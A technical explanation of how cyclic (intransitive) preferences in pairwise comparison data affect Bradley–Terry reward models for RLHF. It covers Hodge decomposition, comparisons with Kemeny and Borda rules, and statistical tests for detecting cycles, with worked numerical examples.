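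Some graphs cannot have a harmonic part. Lim shows that this part is zero if every loop of four or more items has a shortcut, an edge between two of its items that are not neighbors on the loop. It is also zero on a wheel, where raters compare items round a ring and compare each of them with one common item, such as a reference answer. If raters compare every pair, the harmonic part is always zero. Okahara and colleagues assume that a preference exists for every pair, even those nobody compared, so that their model needs only a gradient part and a curl part.

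Jiang and colleagues call the curl part local and the harmonic part global. They suggest that if the curl part dominates, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful but the order of widely separated items is reliable. We could then trust the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items, but not that of the 27th, 28th and 29th.

The definitions do not guarantee this. Suppose raters compare every pair among A, B, C and D equally often. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would fit every result except that D beats A by 1 instead of losing by 3. The least-squares scores are then 0.5 for A and B, and −0.5 for C and D.

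| Pair | Data | Gradient part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over D | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of squares | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Because raters compared every pair, the cyclic part is all curl. Curl is called "local" because it can be built from cycles of three items, but those items need not be close in rank. Here, the largest error is on A and D, the best and worst items by every other comparison.

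### A cyclic part without a majority cycle

The cyclic part measures how far the data depart from additivity, the rule that log odds add up along a chain of comparisons. It can therefore be nonzero without a majority cycle. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show that even without such a cycle, the scores can rank players in the wrong order. In their example, one player narrowly beats two others, one of whom beats the other by a wide margin.

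The reversal in Xing's example, where A beats B and C with log odds of 0.4 and B beats C with log odds of 2.0, arises in the same way. A's least-squares score is (0.4 + 0.4)/3, or 0.27, and B's is (−0.4 + 2.0)/3, or 0.53, so B ranks above A even though A beats both others. If A beats both others with log odds of a, and B beats C with log odds of b, B ranks first whenever b is more than three times a. For example, if A beats each of the others 60% of the time, B ranks first if it beats C more than about 77% of the time.

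The cyclic part in Xing's example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.67. Strang and colleagues prove that a nonzero cyclic part, taken alone, always contains a majority cycle like this one, but the full data may not, because the gradient part can outweigh it. Here the gradient part puts A ahead of C by 1.07 and the cyclic part puts C ahead by 0.67, so A beats C by 0.4 in the data. The data therefore have no majority cycle, even though their cyclic share is 31%, higher than the 20% in the example with D, which has one.

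For three items that raters compare equally often, the cyclic share is the square of the cycle sum divided by three times the sum of the squared log odds. In a majority cycle, all three log odds have the same sign around the loop, so the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares, and the share is above one third. Without a majority cycle, at least one of the log odds is zero or has the opposite sign, and the share cannot exceed two thirds. A share below one third therefore rules out a majority cycle, a share above two thirds guarantees one, and a share between these limits is possible either way. Strang and colleagues give an example close to the upper limit, in which A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 51% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C with no cycle, yet the cyclic share is 66%.

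With more items, a majority cycle can exist at any cyclic share above zero. Suppose raters compare A, B and C with ten items like D instead of one, and those ten are all tied with each other. The cyclic share falls from 20% to 2.4%, even though raters' preferences among A, B and C have not changed.

### Log odds or win rates

The method works on any numbers that change sign when you reverse the pair. Jiang and colleagues list four kinds: the average difference between ratings, the average log ratio of ratings, the win rate minus the loss rate, and the log odds. The choice affects the cyclic share. In the example with D, the win rate minus the loss rate is 0.46 for each step of the circle and 0.76 for each win over D, which makes the cyclic share 27%, compared with 20% using log odds.

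A change of scale can also create a cyclic part. If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 6, 3 and 0, the log odds have no cyclic part. Win rate minus loss rate is 0.905 for A over B, 0.905 for B over C and 0.995 for A over C. For this scale to have no cyclic part either, the third value would have to equal the sum of the first two, 1.81, but it can't exceed 1. The cyclic share on this scale is 8%, even though a Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly.

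Comparison data can also have no cyclic part when measured by differences in win rate but a small one when measured by log odds. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, the differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the first two add up exactly to the third. The log odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20. The first two add up to only 1.70, so the cyclic share is 1.3%.

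Rescaling the win rates can sometimes correct a wrong ranking. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example of four players with a clear order, in which ordinary Elo rates the third player above the second. After a nonlinear rescaling, the ratings put all four players in the right order.

A change of scale that keeps each pair's winner ahead may remove milder departures from additivity, but it cannot remove a majority cycle. Replacing the logistic function has the same limits. For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, log odds are the right choice because they are the only scale on which a zero cyclic part means that the model can reproduce the data.

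### Comparison with Kemeny's ranking

Kemeny's rule, an older way to deal with inconsistent votes, chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Jiang and colleagues say the main advantage of their method over this rule is that it is faster to compute. Finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard with four or more voters, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Checking every ranking of 20 items would involve more than two billion billion rankings. Finding the least-squares scores only requires solving a system with one equation per item. The work grows with the cube of the number of items, so 100 items take on the order of a million arithmetic operations.

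Separating the curl part from the harmonic part can take much more computation, because 100 items can form 161,700 triangles. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with up to the ninth power of the number of items, although faster methods exist when few pairs have been compared. Calculating the cyclic share does not require this step, because it depends only on the scores and the data.

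For a single prompt, however, Kemeny's rule is still practical. With nine responses, a computer can check all 362,880 possible rankings. The difference in computing time matters for large collections, such as a leaderboard with dozens of models.

The two methods can also disagree about the order. In the example where D beats A, contrary to the other results, Kemeny's ranking is A, B, C, D, which goes against only one of the six majorities. The least-squares scores tie A with B and C with D, and the cyclic share is 67%. In Xing's example, Kemeny's rule puts A first, as it always does with an item that beats every other, while the least-squares scores put B first. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of Kemeny's rule. They cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far Kemeny's ranking and the Borda count can differ when every voter ranks every item. Each method always places the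 other's top item above the other's bottom item, but the two orders can otherwise differ in any way.

Kemeny's rule is arguably the better choice if a developer needs only a ranking, but it doesn't provide score differences for reinforcement learning to use.

### The certificate of reliability

Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking alone gives an incomplete picture of the data and should come with a "certificate of reliability", which is the size of the cyclic part. If the cyclic part is small, score differences account for most of the data. If it is large, they see no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cycles. They do not assume that the cyclic part is error, since it may be a real feature of people's preferences.

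They also propose a check for individual pairs, which they tested on Netflix movie ratings. The relative curl of a pair within a triangle is the triangle's curl divided by three times the score gap between the two items. A value above 1 or below −1 means the cycle affects the pair more than the scores do. In the example with D, the triangle of A, B and D has a curl of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the score gap between A and D is 2. Their relative curl is 1/6, so A's place above D is reliable. A and B have equal scores, so their relative curl is infinite and the scores can't determine their order.

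The check on pairs is needed because the overall cyclic share can be misleading. In the example with ten weak items, the share is only 2.4% even though the three best responses form a cycle, and reinforcement learning would favor those three. The share can also be high when there is a clear order, as in the 66% case.

Cyclic shares are also hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. Among nine fully compared items, score differences can vary in only 8 independent ways, while cyclic patterns can vary in 28. If the numbers on the 36 edges were independent draws from the same bell curve, with no underlying ranking, the expected cyclic share would be 28/36, or 78%, compared with 33% for three items. Similarly, Strang and colleagues prove that tournaments whose outcomes depend on the players' randomly drawn traits are more cyclic on average when more pairs of players could meet. The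 same cyclic share can therefore be high for three items and low for nine, even before allowing for sampling noise.

A cyclic share of zero is little evidence against cyclic preferences if the comparison graph has no loops, as in a preference dataset with one pair of responses per prompt. To test for cyclic preferences, a developer has to collect comparisons that form loops.

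## Analysis and simulation: what a Bradley–Terry model learns from cyclic data

When preferences have a cyclic part, a reward model's training loss still falls and levels off as usual, and every response gets a score. On average, these scores fit the raters' choices as closely as any scores can. But they can contradict the majority's choice on some pairs, and their order can depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

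### The scores that training settles on

Suppose response i beats response j with pooled probability p, and the model predicts q. Averaged over many votes, the training loss for this pair is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

H(p) is the entropy of the raters' choices, the loss that remains even when the prediction is perfect, because raters disagree. KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The scores affect only the KL term. Pukdee and colleagues therefore describe Bradley–Terry training as finding the scores whose predictions diverge least from the data on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

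If scores can vary freely, there is only one best set, up to an additive constant. Xing proves this for connected graphs without unanimous pairs. The loss curves upward whenever a score difference changes, and it grows without limit as any difference between compared responses becomes very large, so it has a single lowest point. At that point, the derivative with respect to every score is zero:

Σ w(i,j) σ(s(i) − s(j)) = Σ w(i,j) p(i,j), summed over the items j compared with i.

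The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the number response i actually had. The model matches every response's total, even if it mispredicts individual pairs.

The least-squares equations behind Hodge decomposition have the same form, with log odds in place of probabilities. For small x, σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4, so the two sets of equations have nearly the same solution when all preferences are weak. The Bradley–Terry scores then nearly equal those of the gradient part, and training discards the cyclic part. Xing shows that the gap between the solutions shrinks with the cube of the log odds, so halving all the log odds cuts it to about an eighth.

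The match is only approximate for strong preferences. At log odds of 1, the straight line gives 75% and the true probability is 73%. At log odds of 3, the line gives an impossible 125%, while the true probability is 95%. Raising a response's log odds from 3 to 5 adds only four percentage points to its win rate, so it barely affects the Bradley–Terry fit, but the least-squares fit reflects the whole increase in log odds.

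### What a cycle costs in training loss

In Condorcet's balanced cycle, each of the three responses beats the next one in two thirds of comparisons. Every response has the same number of wins, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.6931 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per comparison. A model that could represent the cycle would have a loss of 0.6365, so restricting the model to one score per response raises the loss by 0.0566 nats.

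This extra loss is approximately the average squared size of the cyclic part per comparison, divided by eight. The dataset here is entirely cyclic, with log odds of ln 2 on each pair, so the approximation gives (ln 2)²/8, or 0.060 nats.

The factor of 1/8 comes from the curvature of the divergence. As a function of the predicted log odds t, the divergence for one pair and its slope are both zero at the true log odds y. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability, and this is never more than 1/4. The divergence is therefore at most (t − y)²/8. If the model uses the least-squares scores, the errors are the cyclic part, and the best scores give a total divergence that is no larger. The rule is therefore an upper bound on the divergence at the best scores. Xing proves that the bound is close to the actual divergence when all log odds are small.

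For a balanced cycle of three responses, we can compare the rule with the exact cost:

| Each response beats the next | Exact cost (nats) | One-eighth rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 67% | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| 73% | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.603 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 2.639 |

The exact excess loss can never exceed ln 2 (0.693) nats, or 1 bit, because the model can always assign equal scores. The rule's estimate has no upper limit, so it is useless for near-unanimous cycles. The rule worked well on the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analyzed. With the best scores for 32 language models, the excess loss was 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the rule predicted 0.0038. Part of this loss is sampling noise.

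The training loss alone does not distinguish a perfectly balanced cycle from three responses that raters like equally, because both produce equal scores and a loss of 0.693. In both cases, reinforcement learning leaves the relative frequencies of the three responses unchanged, because the formula for the best policy multiplies each by the same factor. A perfectly balanced cycle therefore does little damage beyond the lost information. Unbalanced data can do more damage, because the scores then favor some responses over others.

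### Why the fitted order follows average win rates

If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. This is the Borda count voting rule applied to pooled probabilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result for unlimited data with randomly chosen pairs. Their proof covers anything that influences the choices but is hidden from the model, such as the rater's identity, or the criterion used for each comparison when a developer combines comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness.

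The result follows from the equations for the totals. For any number x, let F(x) be the sum of σ(x − s(j)) over all responses j. At the best fit, F(s(i)) equals response i's total of win probabilities plus 1/2, where the 1/2 is the term for j = i. F is the same function for every response and always increases with x, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when its total is higher.

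In the earlier example, A beats both B and C with log odds of 0.4, and B beats C with log odds of 2.0. This is a case of Xing's general form, which has log odds of ε, ε and 5ε, and in which the better response wins every majority. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, but B wins 64% because its large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The fit therefore gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0.

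| Pair | Data | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 47% |
| A beats C | 60% | 73% |
| B beats C | 88% | 75% |

The model's prediction for each pair is off by 13 percentage points. A beats B more often than predicted, B beats C more often than predicted, and C beats A more often than predicted, so the errors cancel in each response's total wins. A developer who checks only those totals will find nothing wrong. If a language model starts out writing A and B equally often, reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 makes it write B 3.4 times as often as A, though 60% of raters prefer A.

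The Bradley–Terry model can rank B above A only if A's winning margins are small enough, while the least-squares scores have no such limit. Suppose A beats each of the others with probability p, and B beats C with probability q. A's win probabilities add up to 2p and B's to 1 − p + q, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first only if q exceeds 3p − 1. At p = 60%, B has to beat C more than 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the least-squares scores. If A beats each of the others at least two thirds of the time, q would have to exceed 1, so the Bradley–Terry model always ranks A first. The least-squares scores can still put B first. With ε = 1, for example, A beats each of the others 73% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. Least squares gives B 3.33 and A 2.67, while the Bradley–Terry fit gives A 2.01 and B 1.68, with C at 0 in both cases. When preferences are this strong, the least-squares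 scores from the Hodge decomposition do not reliably predict the order a reward model will learn.

Whether ranking by average win rate is a fault depends on what the developer wants. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red is preferred seven times, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score even though three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but one could also defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that language models' tendency towards safe, average answers may come partly from this loss and not only from deliberate safety training.

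Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, and this problem is harder to defend. If the three people who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red's total falls to four, green's rises to five, and blue wins with six.

The link to the Borda count assumes that each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the link fails for a reward function that is linear in fixed features, because such a function cannot produce every ranking the Borda count may require. Developers usually train the whole network, not just its final layer, so a large reward model should be closer to the case where each response can have any score.

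### How the choice of pairs can create a ranking

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log odds of 1, and that raters compare A with B twice as often as either other pair. Nothing in the probabilities favors any response. The least-squares equations are

- for A: 2(a − b) + (a − c) = 2 − 1 = 1
- for B: 2(b − a) + (b − c) = −2 + 1 = −1
- for C: (c − a) + (c − b) = 1 − 1 = 0

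where a, b and c are the scores. If the scores sum to zero, the solution is 0.2 for A, 0 for C and −0.2 for B. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives nearly the same numbers, 0.19, 0 and −0.19.

The ranking A, C, B comes entirely from the sampling plan. Comparing B with C twice as often as the other pairs would put B first, and doing the same for C and A would put C first. The ranking agrees with only one of the three majorities, A over B, while the order A, B, C would agree with two. With β at 0.1, reinforcement learning would make the model produce A about 42 times as often as B and six times as often as C, even though C beats A 73% of the time.

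Such imbalances can arise unintentionally. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that adding similar options can change the winner under the Borda count. In Condorcet's balanced cycle, suppose the language model also produces B′, a reworded version of B that raters like equally, and raters compare every pair equally often. A now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 56%. B and B′ stay at 50%, and C, which usually loses to both, drops to 44%, so A wins. Near-duplicates like B′ are likely because developers often draw all the responses for a prompt from the same language model.

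Neither effect can occur when the data have no cyclic part, so a developer can test a reward model's ranking by refitting the model with different weights on the pairs. If the ranking changes by more than sampling noise would explain, it depends on which comparisons were collected as well as on the raters' preferences.

### Do richer features make cycles worse?

So far, every response has had its own score, but a network that represents two responses by the same features must give them the same one. Dong, Yu and Poupart, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the two kinds of error described earlier by splitting the excess loss, which is the loss beyond the raters' own entropy:

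- Embedding loss is the average divergence between the true win probabilities and the probabilities left after averaging over responses that the features cannot tell apart.
- Agreement cost is the average divergence between those averaged probabilities and the model's predictions.

The parts add up exactly. The predictions are the same for all pairs with the same features, so the second part depends on the true probabilities only through their average.

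Condorcet's balanced cycle illustrates the split. Dong and colleagues give the three responses the feature codes 10, 01 and 11. A model that uses only the first digit cannot distinguish the first response from the third. One of these beats the second response two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so they average 50%. All the averaged probabilities are 50%, and equal scores fit them perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats. With both digits, the model can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss falls to zero. The cycle is now visible, so the agreement cost rises to 0.057 nats and the total loss stays the same.

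Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the average divergence between the model and the data. The model's errors around a triangle must add up to the cycle sum C, so their mean square is at least C²/9. If the predictions are no more extreme than the data, the divergence on each pair is at least κ/2 times the squared error, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. For three responses compared equally often, the average divergence is therefore at least κC²/18. In the balanced cycle, κ is 2/9 and C is 2.08, which gives a lower limit of 0.053 nats. The one-eighth rule gives an upper limit of 0.060, and the true value is 0.057.

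Their main theorem shows that adding features without removing any never increases the squared error from merging responses. It also gives a lower bound on the frequency of majority cycles, weighted by how far the pairs are from unanimous, and adding features never reduces this bound. They argue that an intermediate number of features may therefore be best, but acknowledge that the actual frequency of cycles may fall even as the bound rises.

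To test the theory, they simulated several types of raters. Each type had consistent scores that combined a shared ranking, a component that forms cycles across the types, and random noise. Each item had a binary code, and the model could see only its first few digits. They also used three real datasets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of kinds of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations), with features from a pretrained language model. As the number of features grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose in all four datasets. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

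The rise in agreement cost fits the theory, but the middle minimum does not show that richer features are harmful. A model with more features can still give the same scores as before, so the lowest loss it can reach never rises, with or without cycles. In the simulation, where each longer code contains the shorter one, an increase in the total must come from imperfect fitting or noisy estimates. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may stop short of the best fit when there are many groups of items. In their tests of direct preference optimization, they kept the trained language model fixed and averaged its implied scores within each group, so those scores were not the best available either. Larger models can also overfit and do worse on new data, even without cycles.

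Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of refitting the scores and then shifting the responses towards high-scoring ones. Total excess loss rose over the rounds, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of features. They prove that this process can settle only when all remaining responses have equal scores, because each round multiplies a response's current frequency by a function of its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model can settle while scores still differ.

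### When one vote per pair restores the majority order

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they can overrule majorities. They answer that developers usually have only one rater judge each pair. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one vote, though different raters may judge different pairs. Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted order respects all the majorities whenever these form a consistent ranking. If one response beats all the others, it gets the highest score even when the others form a cycle.

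The proof uses the same equations for the totals. With one vote per pair, each win probability in the data is 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of responses it beat. In a consistent ranking of n responses, the top one beat n − 1 others, the next beat n − 2, and so on. A narrow majority now counts as much as a wide one, so B can no longer overtake A by beating C decisively. If the three votes on A, B and C form a cycle, each response has one win and all three scores are equal.

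However, each majority in this theorem is a single vote. In the example where 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, one random vote per pair makes A win both its comparisons in 36% of datasets, B in 35% and C in 5%. The remaining 24% are cyclic. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows whichever result the votes produced, so it ranks A, the population's choice, first in only about 36% of datasets.

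The assumption also has to hold for each prompt separately, with scores that can vary freely from one prompt to the next. If there are a thousand nearly identical prompts, each with the same three kinds of response and one vote per pair, a network that treats the prompts alike has to fit the share of votes across all of them. This brings back the pooled probabilities and the ranking by average win rate. A network could fit every individual vote only by memorizing it. One rater per pair therefore protects majorities only if the model does not generalize, but developers want it to generalize.

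Xiao and colleagues support their assumption with OpenAI's practice of collecting several responses per prompt. But in that practice, a single rater ranked all the responses, so a model with free scores would learn that rater's order. The theorem matters most where raters vote separately on every pair of at least three responses. Even then, it requires the same number of votes for every pair. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, whom Xiao and colleagues cite, showed that unequal numbers of comparisons can make the fit contradict the majority order.

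When a model is trained on single votes that form a consistent ranking, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the score gaps grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite. The penalty preserves the scores' order, since it only adds another increasing term to F. But the size of the gaps, which reinforcement learning uses, then depends on the penalty's strength.

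Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of keeping labeling costs down. They propose that developers who collect several votes per pair replace those votes with a single label for the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as Copeland's voting rule. In the example, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so the model ranks them correctly.

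This change fixes the reversal but discards the margins. A 51% majority has the same effect as a 99% one, so the scores no longer reflect how divided the raters were. It also needs many raters, because if 60% of the population prefers A to B, three randomly chosen raters produce a majority for A only 65% of the time. In Condorcet's balanced cycle, each response beats exactly one other, so Copeland's rule gives all three the same score, just as ordinary training does.

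## Statistical detection: what a cyclic remainder can establish

The calculations so far used exact win probabilities, but a developer has only vote counts, which vary by chance. A loop of comparisons therefore almost always shows some cyclic part, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. The cyclic part is informative only if the dataset contains loops and enough votes on them to rule out chance.

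### Counting the loops in a dataset

A connected comparison graph has

edges − items + 1

independent loops, one for each edge outside a spanning tree. Every other loop is a combination of these. A tree has none. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their test statistic is always zero on a tree, so no number of votes can reveal a misfit there. They add that detection requires an inconsistent triangle, which is too strict. The square of four items from the Hodge examples has no triangle, but it does have one loop, and the statistic responds to that loop's cycle sum.

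The number of loops in a preference dataset is the sum of the loops in each prompt. A prompt with one pair of responses has 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 loops, so a dataset of a million such prompts also has none.

For Chatbot Arena, the number of loops depends on what the items are. If the items are responses, there are normally no loops, because each prompt has only one pair of answers. Xing treats the language models as the items and keeps 32 models and 74 well-compared pairs, which form 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops. These loops can be used to test whether one score per language model fits the votes, but not whether one score per response does.

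InstructGPT's data have four to nine responses per prompt, which gives each prompt between 3 and 28 loops, but one rater ranked all the responses, so a majority cycle was impossible. Hodge decomposition would still report a cyclic part because of the correction that adds half a win to each side. A single vote then counts as 1.5 to 0.5, which gives log odds of 1.10 for every pair, whether the two responses are neighbors in the ranking or the best and the worst. Without a cyclic part, the log odds between the first and third responses would be the sum of the two steps between them, or 2.20. For a perfectly consistent ranking of n responses, the cyclic share is (n − 2)/(3n), or 17% for four responses and 26% for nine. If several raters rank the same responses, however, their pooled rankings can contain a real majority cycle, as Condorcet's do.

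Comparison data cannot establish preferences for pairs that nobody compared. Okahara and colleagues' model assigns a preference to every pair, but they describe its estimates for uncompared pairs as extrapolation.

### How large a cyclic part noise creates

If a pair gets n votes and the true win probability is p, the estimated log odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 4/n for an even pair. The decomposition weights each pair by n, which cancels the n in the variance. Because the errors are squared, they cannot cancel out, so sampling error adds about 4 per independent loop to the weighted squared size of the cyclic part, however many votes there are.

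The true gradient part grows with the number of votes, so the share due to noise shrinks. Suppose raters compare all pairs of nine responses, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and a typical pair has log odds of 0.7 (a 67% win rate). The expected cyclic share is then roughly 35% with 10 votes per pair, 6% with 100 and 0.6% with 1,000. A 6% share would be unremarkable with 100 votes per pair but strong evidence of misfit with 1,000.

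A parametric bootstrap finds the level to beat for a particular dataset:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the votes.
2. Simulate new votes from those scores, with the same number of votes per pair as in the real data.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the real share with the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

The likelihood-ratio test compares the Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives each pair its own probability. Its statistic is twice the difference in total training loss, in nats. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and each pair has many votes, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per independent loop, so its average equals the number of loops. The 5% cutoff is 3.8 for one loop, 41 for 28 loops and 59 for 43. With few votes per pair these cutoffs are unreliable, and the bootstrap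 can give better ones. Xing applied both methods to the Chatbot Arena votes and, with each, rejected the hypothesis that one score per language model fits them.

### How many votes one triangle needs

In Condorcet's balanced cycle, each win rate is two thirds and the log odds sum to 2.08 around the cycle. With n votes per pair, each log odds has a variance of 4.5/n, so the cycle sum has a variance of 13.5/n and a standard error of 3.67/√n. The cycle sum equals two standard errors at n = 12.5, so reaching that threshold takes 13 votes per pair.

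With that sample size, the test detects the cycle only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting the cycle 80% of the time takes about twice as many votes.

| Each response beats the next | Votes per pair, two standard errors | Votes per pair, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 13 | 25 |
| 60% | 34 | 67 |
| 55% | 134 | 263 |
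| 52% | 834 | about 1,640 |

Halving the cycle sum roughly quadruples the votes needed. The table also assumes that the developer picked the triangle in advance. Nine responses form 84 triangles, and about four of them would exceed two standard errors by chance. A developer who searches all 84 needs a cutoff of about 3.4 standard errors, which raises the votes needed from 13 to 37 and from 134 to nearly 400. Testing the whole cyclic part at once avoids this problem but does not identify which responses form the cycle.

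One vote per pair cannot show whether preferences are cyclic without further assumptions. In one possible world, all responses are equally good and every vote is a fair coin toss. In another, raters are unanimous on every pair, but each pair's winner was set beforehand by a separate fair coin toss. The second world has many cycles and the first has none, yet a single vote per pair has the same distribution in both. A second vote on each pair would distinguish them, because the two votes would always agree in the second world but only half the time in the first.

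### Formal tests of the model

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) measures departure from the Bradley–Terry model by the root-mean-square gap between the true win probabilities and those of a nearby Bradley–Terry model. If every pair of n items is compared k times, the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling the number of items therefore helps as much as quadrupling the number of comparisons per pair, provided that the misfit is spread over all the pairs. If the misfit is confined to a cycle among three items, adding other items shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/n, faster than the detection threshold falls, so the cycle becomes harder to detect.

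*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other formulas that turn score differences into probabilities. The test splits the votes in two, fits the scores to one half and measures the misfit on the other. If the true win rate is p, squaring the rate observed in k votes overestimates p² by p(1 − p)/k on average, because of chance variation. The test instead uses W(W − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where W is the number of wins, which equals p² on average. This formula needs at least two votes on a pair, for the same reason as in the coin example. Makur and Singh set the cutoff by simulating data from several hundred models with random scores and taking the 95th percentile of the results.

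The test covers more than one formula, so it can help show whether a rejection is due to the logistic curve alone. It also treats "A shown first, B second" and "B shown first, A second" as separate comparisons, including in the analysis of Chatbot Arena votes. A habit of favoring the first answer could therefore lead to a rejection even if no preferences were cyclic.

Singh and Davidov study comparisons with numerical results, such as a margin of victory. Their main statistic is the weighted squared size of the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues had proposed this quantity as a certificate of reliability but gave no rule for judging it. When the errors are normally distributed, the statistic is a sum of squared random errors, one for each independent loop. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triangles, the test detected the cyclic part 82% of the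 time, compared with 8% for the classical count of circular triads.

Their other simulations show how much detection improves when a test targets the comparisons that contain the cycle. For three weak cycles, the general test succeeded 37% of the time, and a test aimed at the right triangles succeeded 71% of the time. With cycles twice as strong, the general test almost always succeeded, but a test aimed at the wrong triangles succeeded only 35% of the time. When some pairs had far more comparisons than others, using only the well-compared pairs raised the success rate for one weak cycle from 11% to nearly 70%. This gain depended on the cycle lying among those pairs, since loops through pairs with few comparisons added mostly noise. A developer who chooses the pairs after seeing the results would lose the protection against false alarms.

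Rejecting a score model may reveal little about which items form cycles. Singh and Davidov tested nine seasons of American professional basketball, and one score per team failed to fit the results in all nine, with p-values below 0.001 in eight. When they looked for the teams responsible, they found that a team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Two teams meet only a few times per season, so chance alone puts many teams in apparent cycles. The list of cyclic teams is therefore not well supported, although the overall misfit is.

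They also sketch a version for wins and losses, but say it is not fully satisfactory. This version treats a five-point error in a win rate the same at 50% as at 95%, though an error that size is far more likely to arise by chance at 50%. The likelihood-ratio test accounts for this difference.

Like *Voting with the Graph*, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the cyclic part as mainly error and uses its largest entries to find suspect judgments. This makes sense when the items have a true order, as photographs do when ranked by sharpness, but it makes less sense for preferences.

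### A model that estimates the cyclic part

A test gives a yes or no, while the Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues estimates the size of the cyclic part and the uncertainty about it. It sets the log odds that i beats j to

s(i) − s(j) + Σ Φ(i,j,k) + b · x(i,j), where the sum runs over every other item k.

The scores s produce a gradient part, and the triangle loops Φ produce a curl part. The covariates x(i,j) are known facts about the pair, and b measures their effects. Constraints keep the gradient and curl parts orthogonal to the covariate part, so that the data determine all three.

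With ten items, the scores can vary in 9 independent ways and the curl part in 36, so without regularization the model would fit a lot of noise. The model therefore uses a horseshoe prior for the curl part, a starting assumption that most of its components are close to zero. One shared parameter pulls all the components towards zero, and a separate parameter for each lets it stay large if the votes strongly support it. If the data are nearly free of cycles, the model should behave much like an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

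They tested this on simulated data with ten items, 20 comparisons per pair and three covariates. One competing model was the clustered model from *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021), which measures cyclic structure as the distance from a Bradley–Terry fit. The table shows how often each model's 95% intervals contained the true log odds of a pair.

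| Model | Intervals containing the true value | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 36% | 0.78 |
| Clustered model | 67% | 1.01 |
| Hodge model without covariates | 93% | 1.74 |
| Hodge model with covariates | 92% | 1.45 |

The Bradley–Terry intervals were the shortest and the least reliable. They contained the true gradient part 92% of the time, so they were unreliable because they left out the cyclic part. The Hodge models ran in little more than a second, while the clustered model took over ten minutes.

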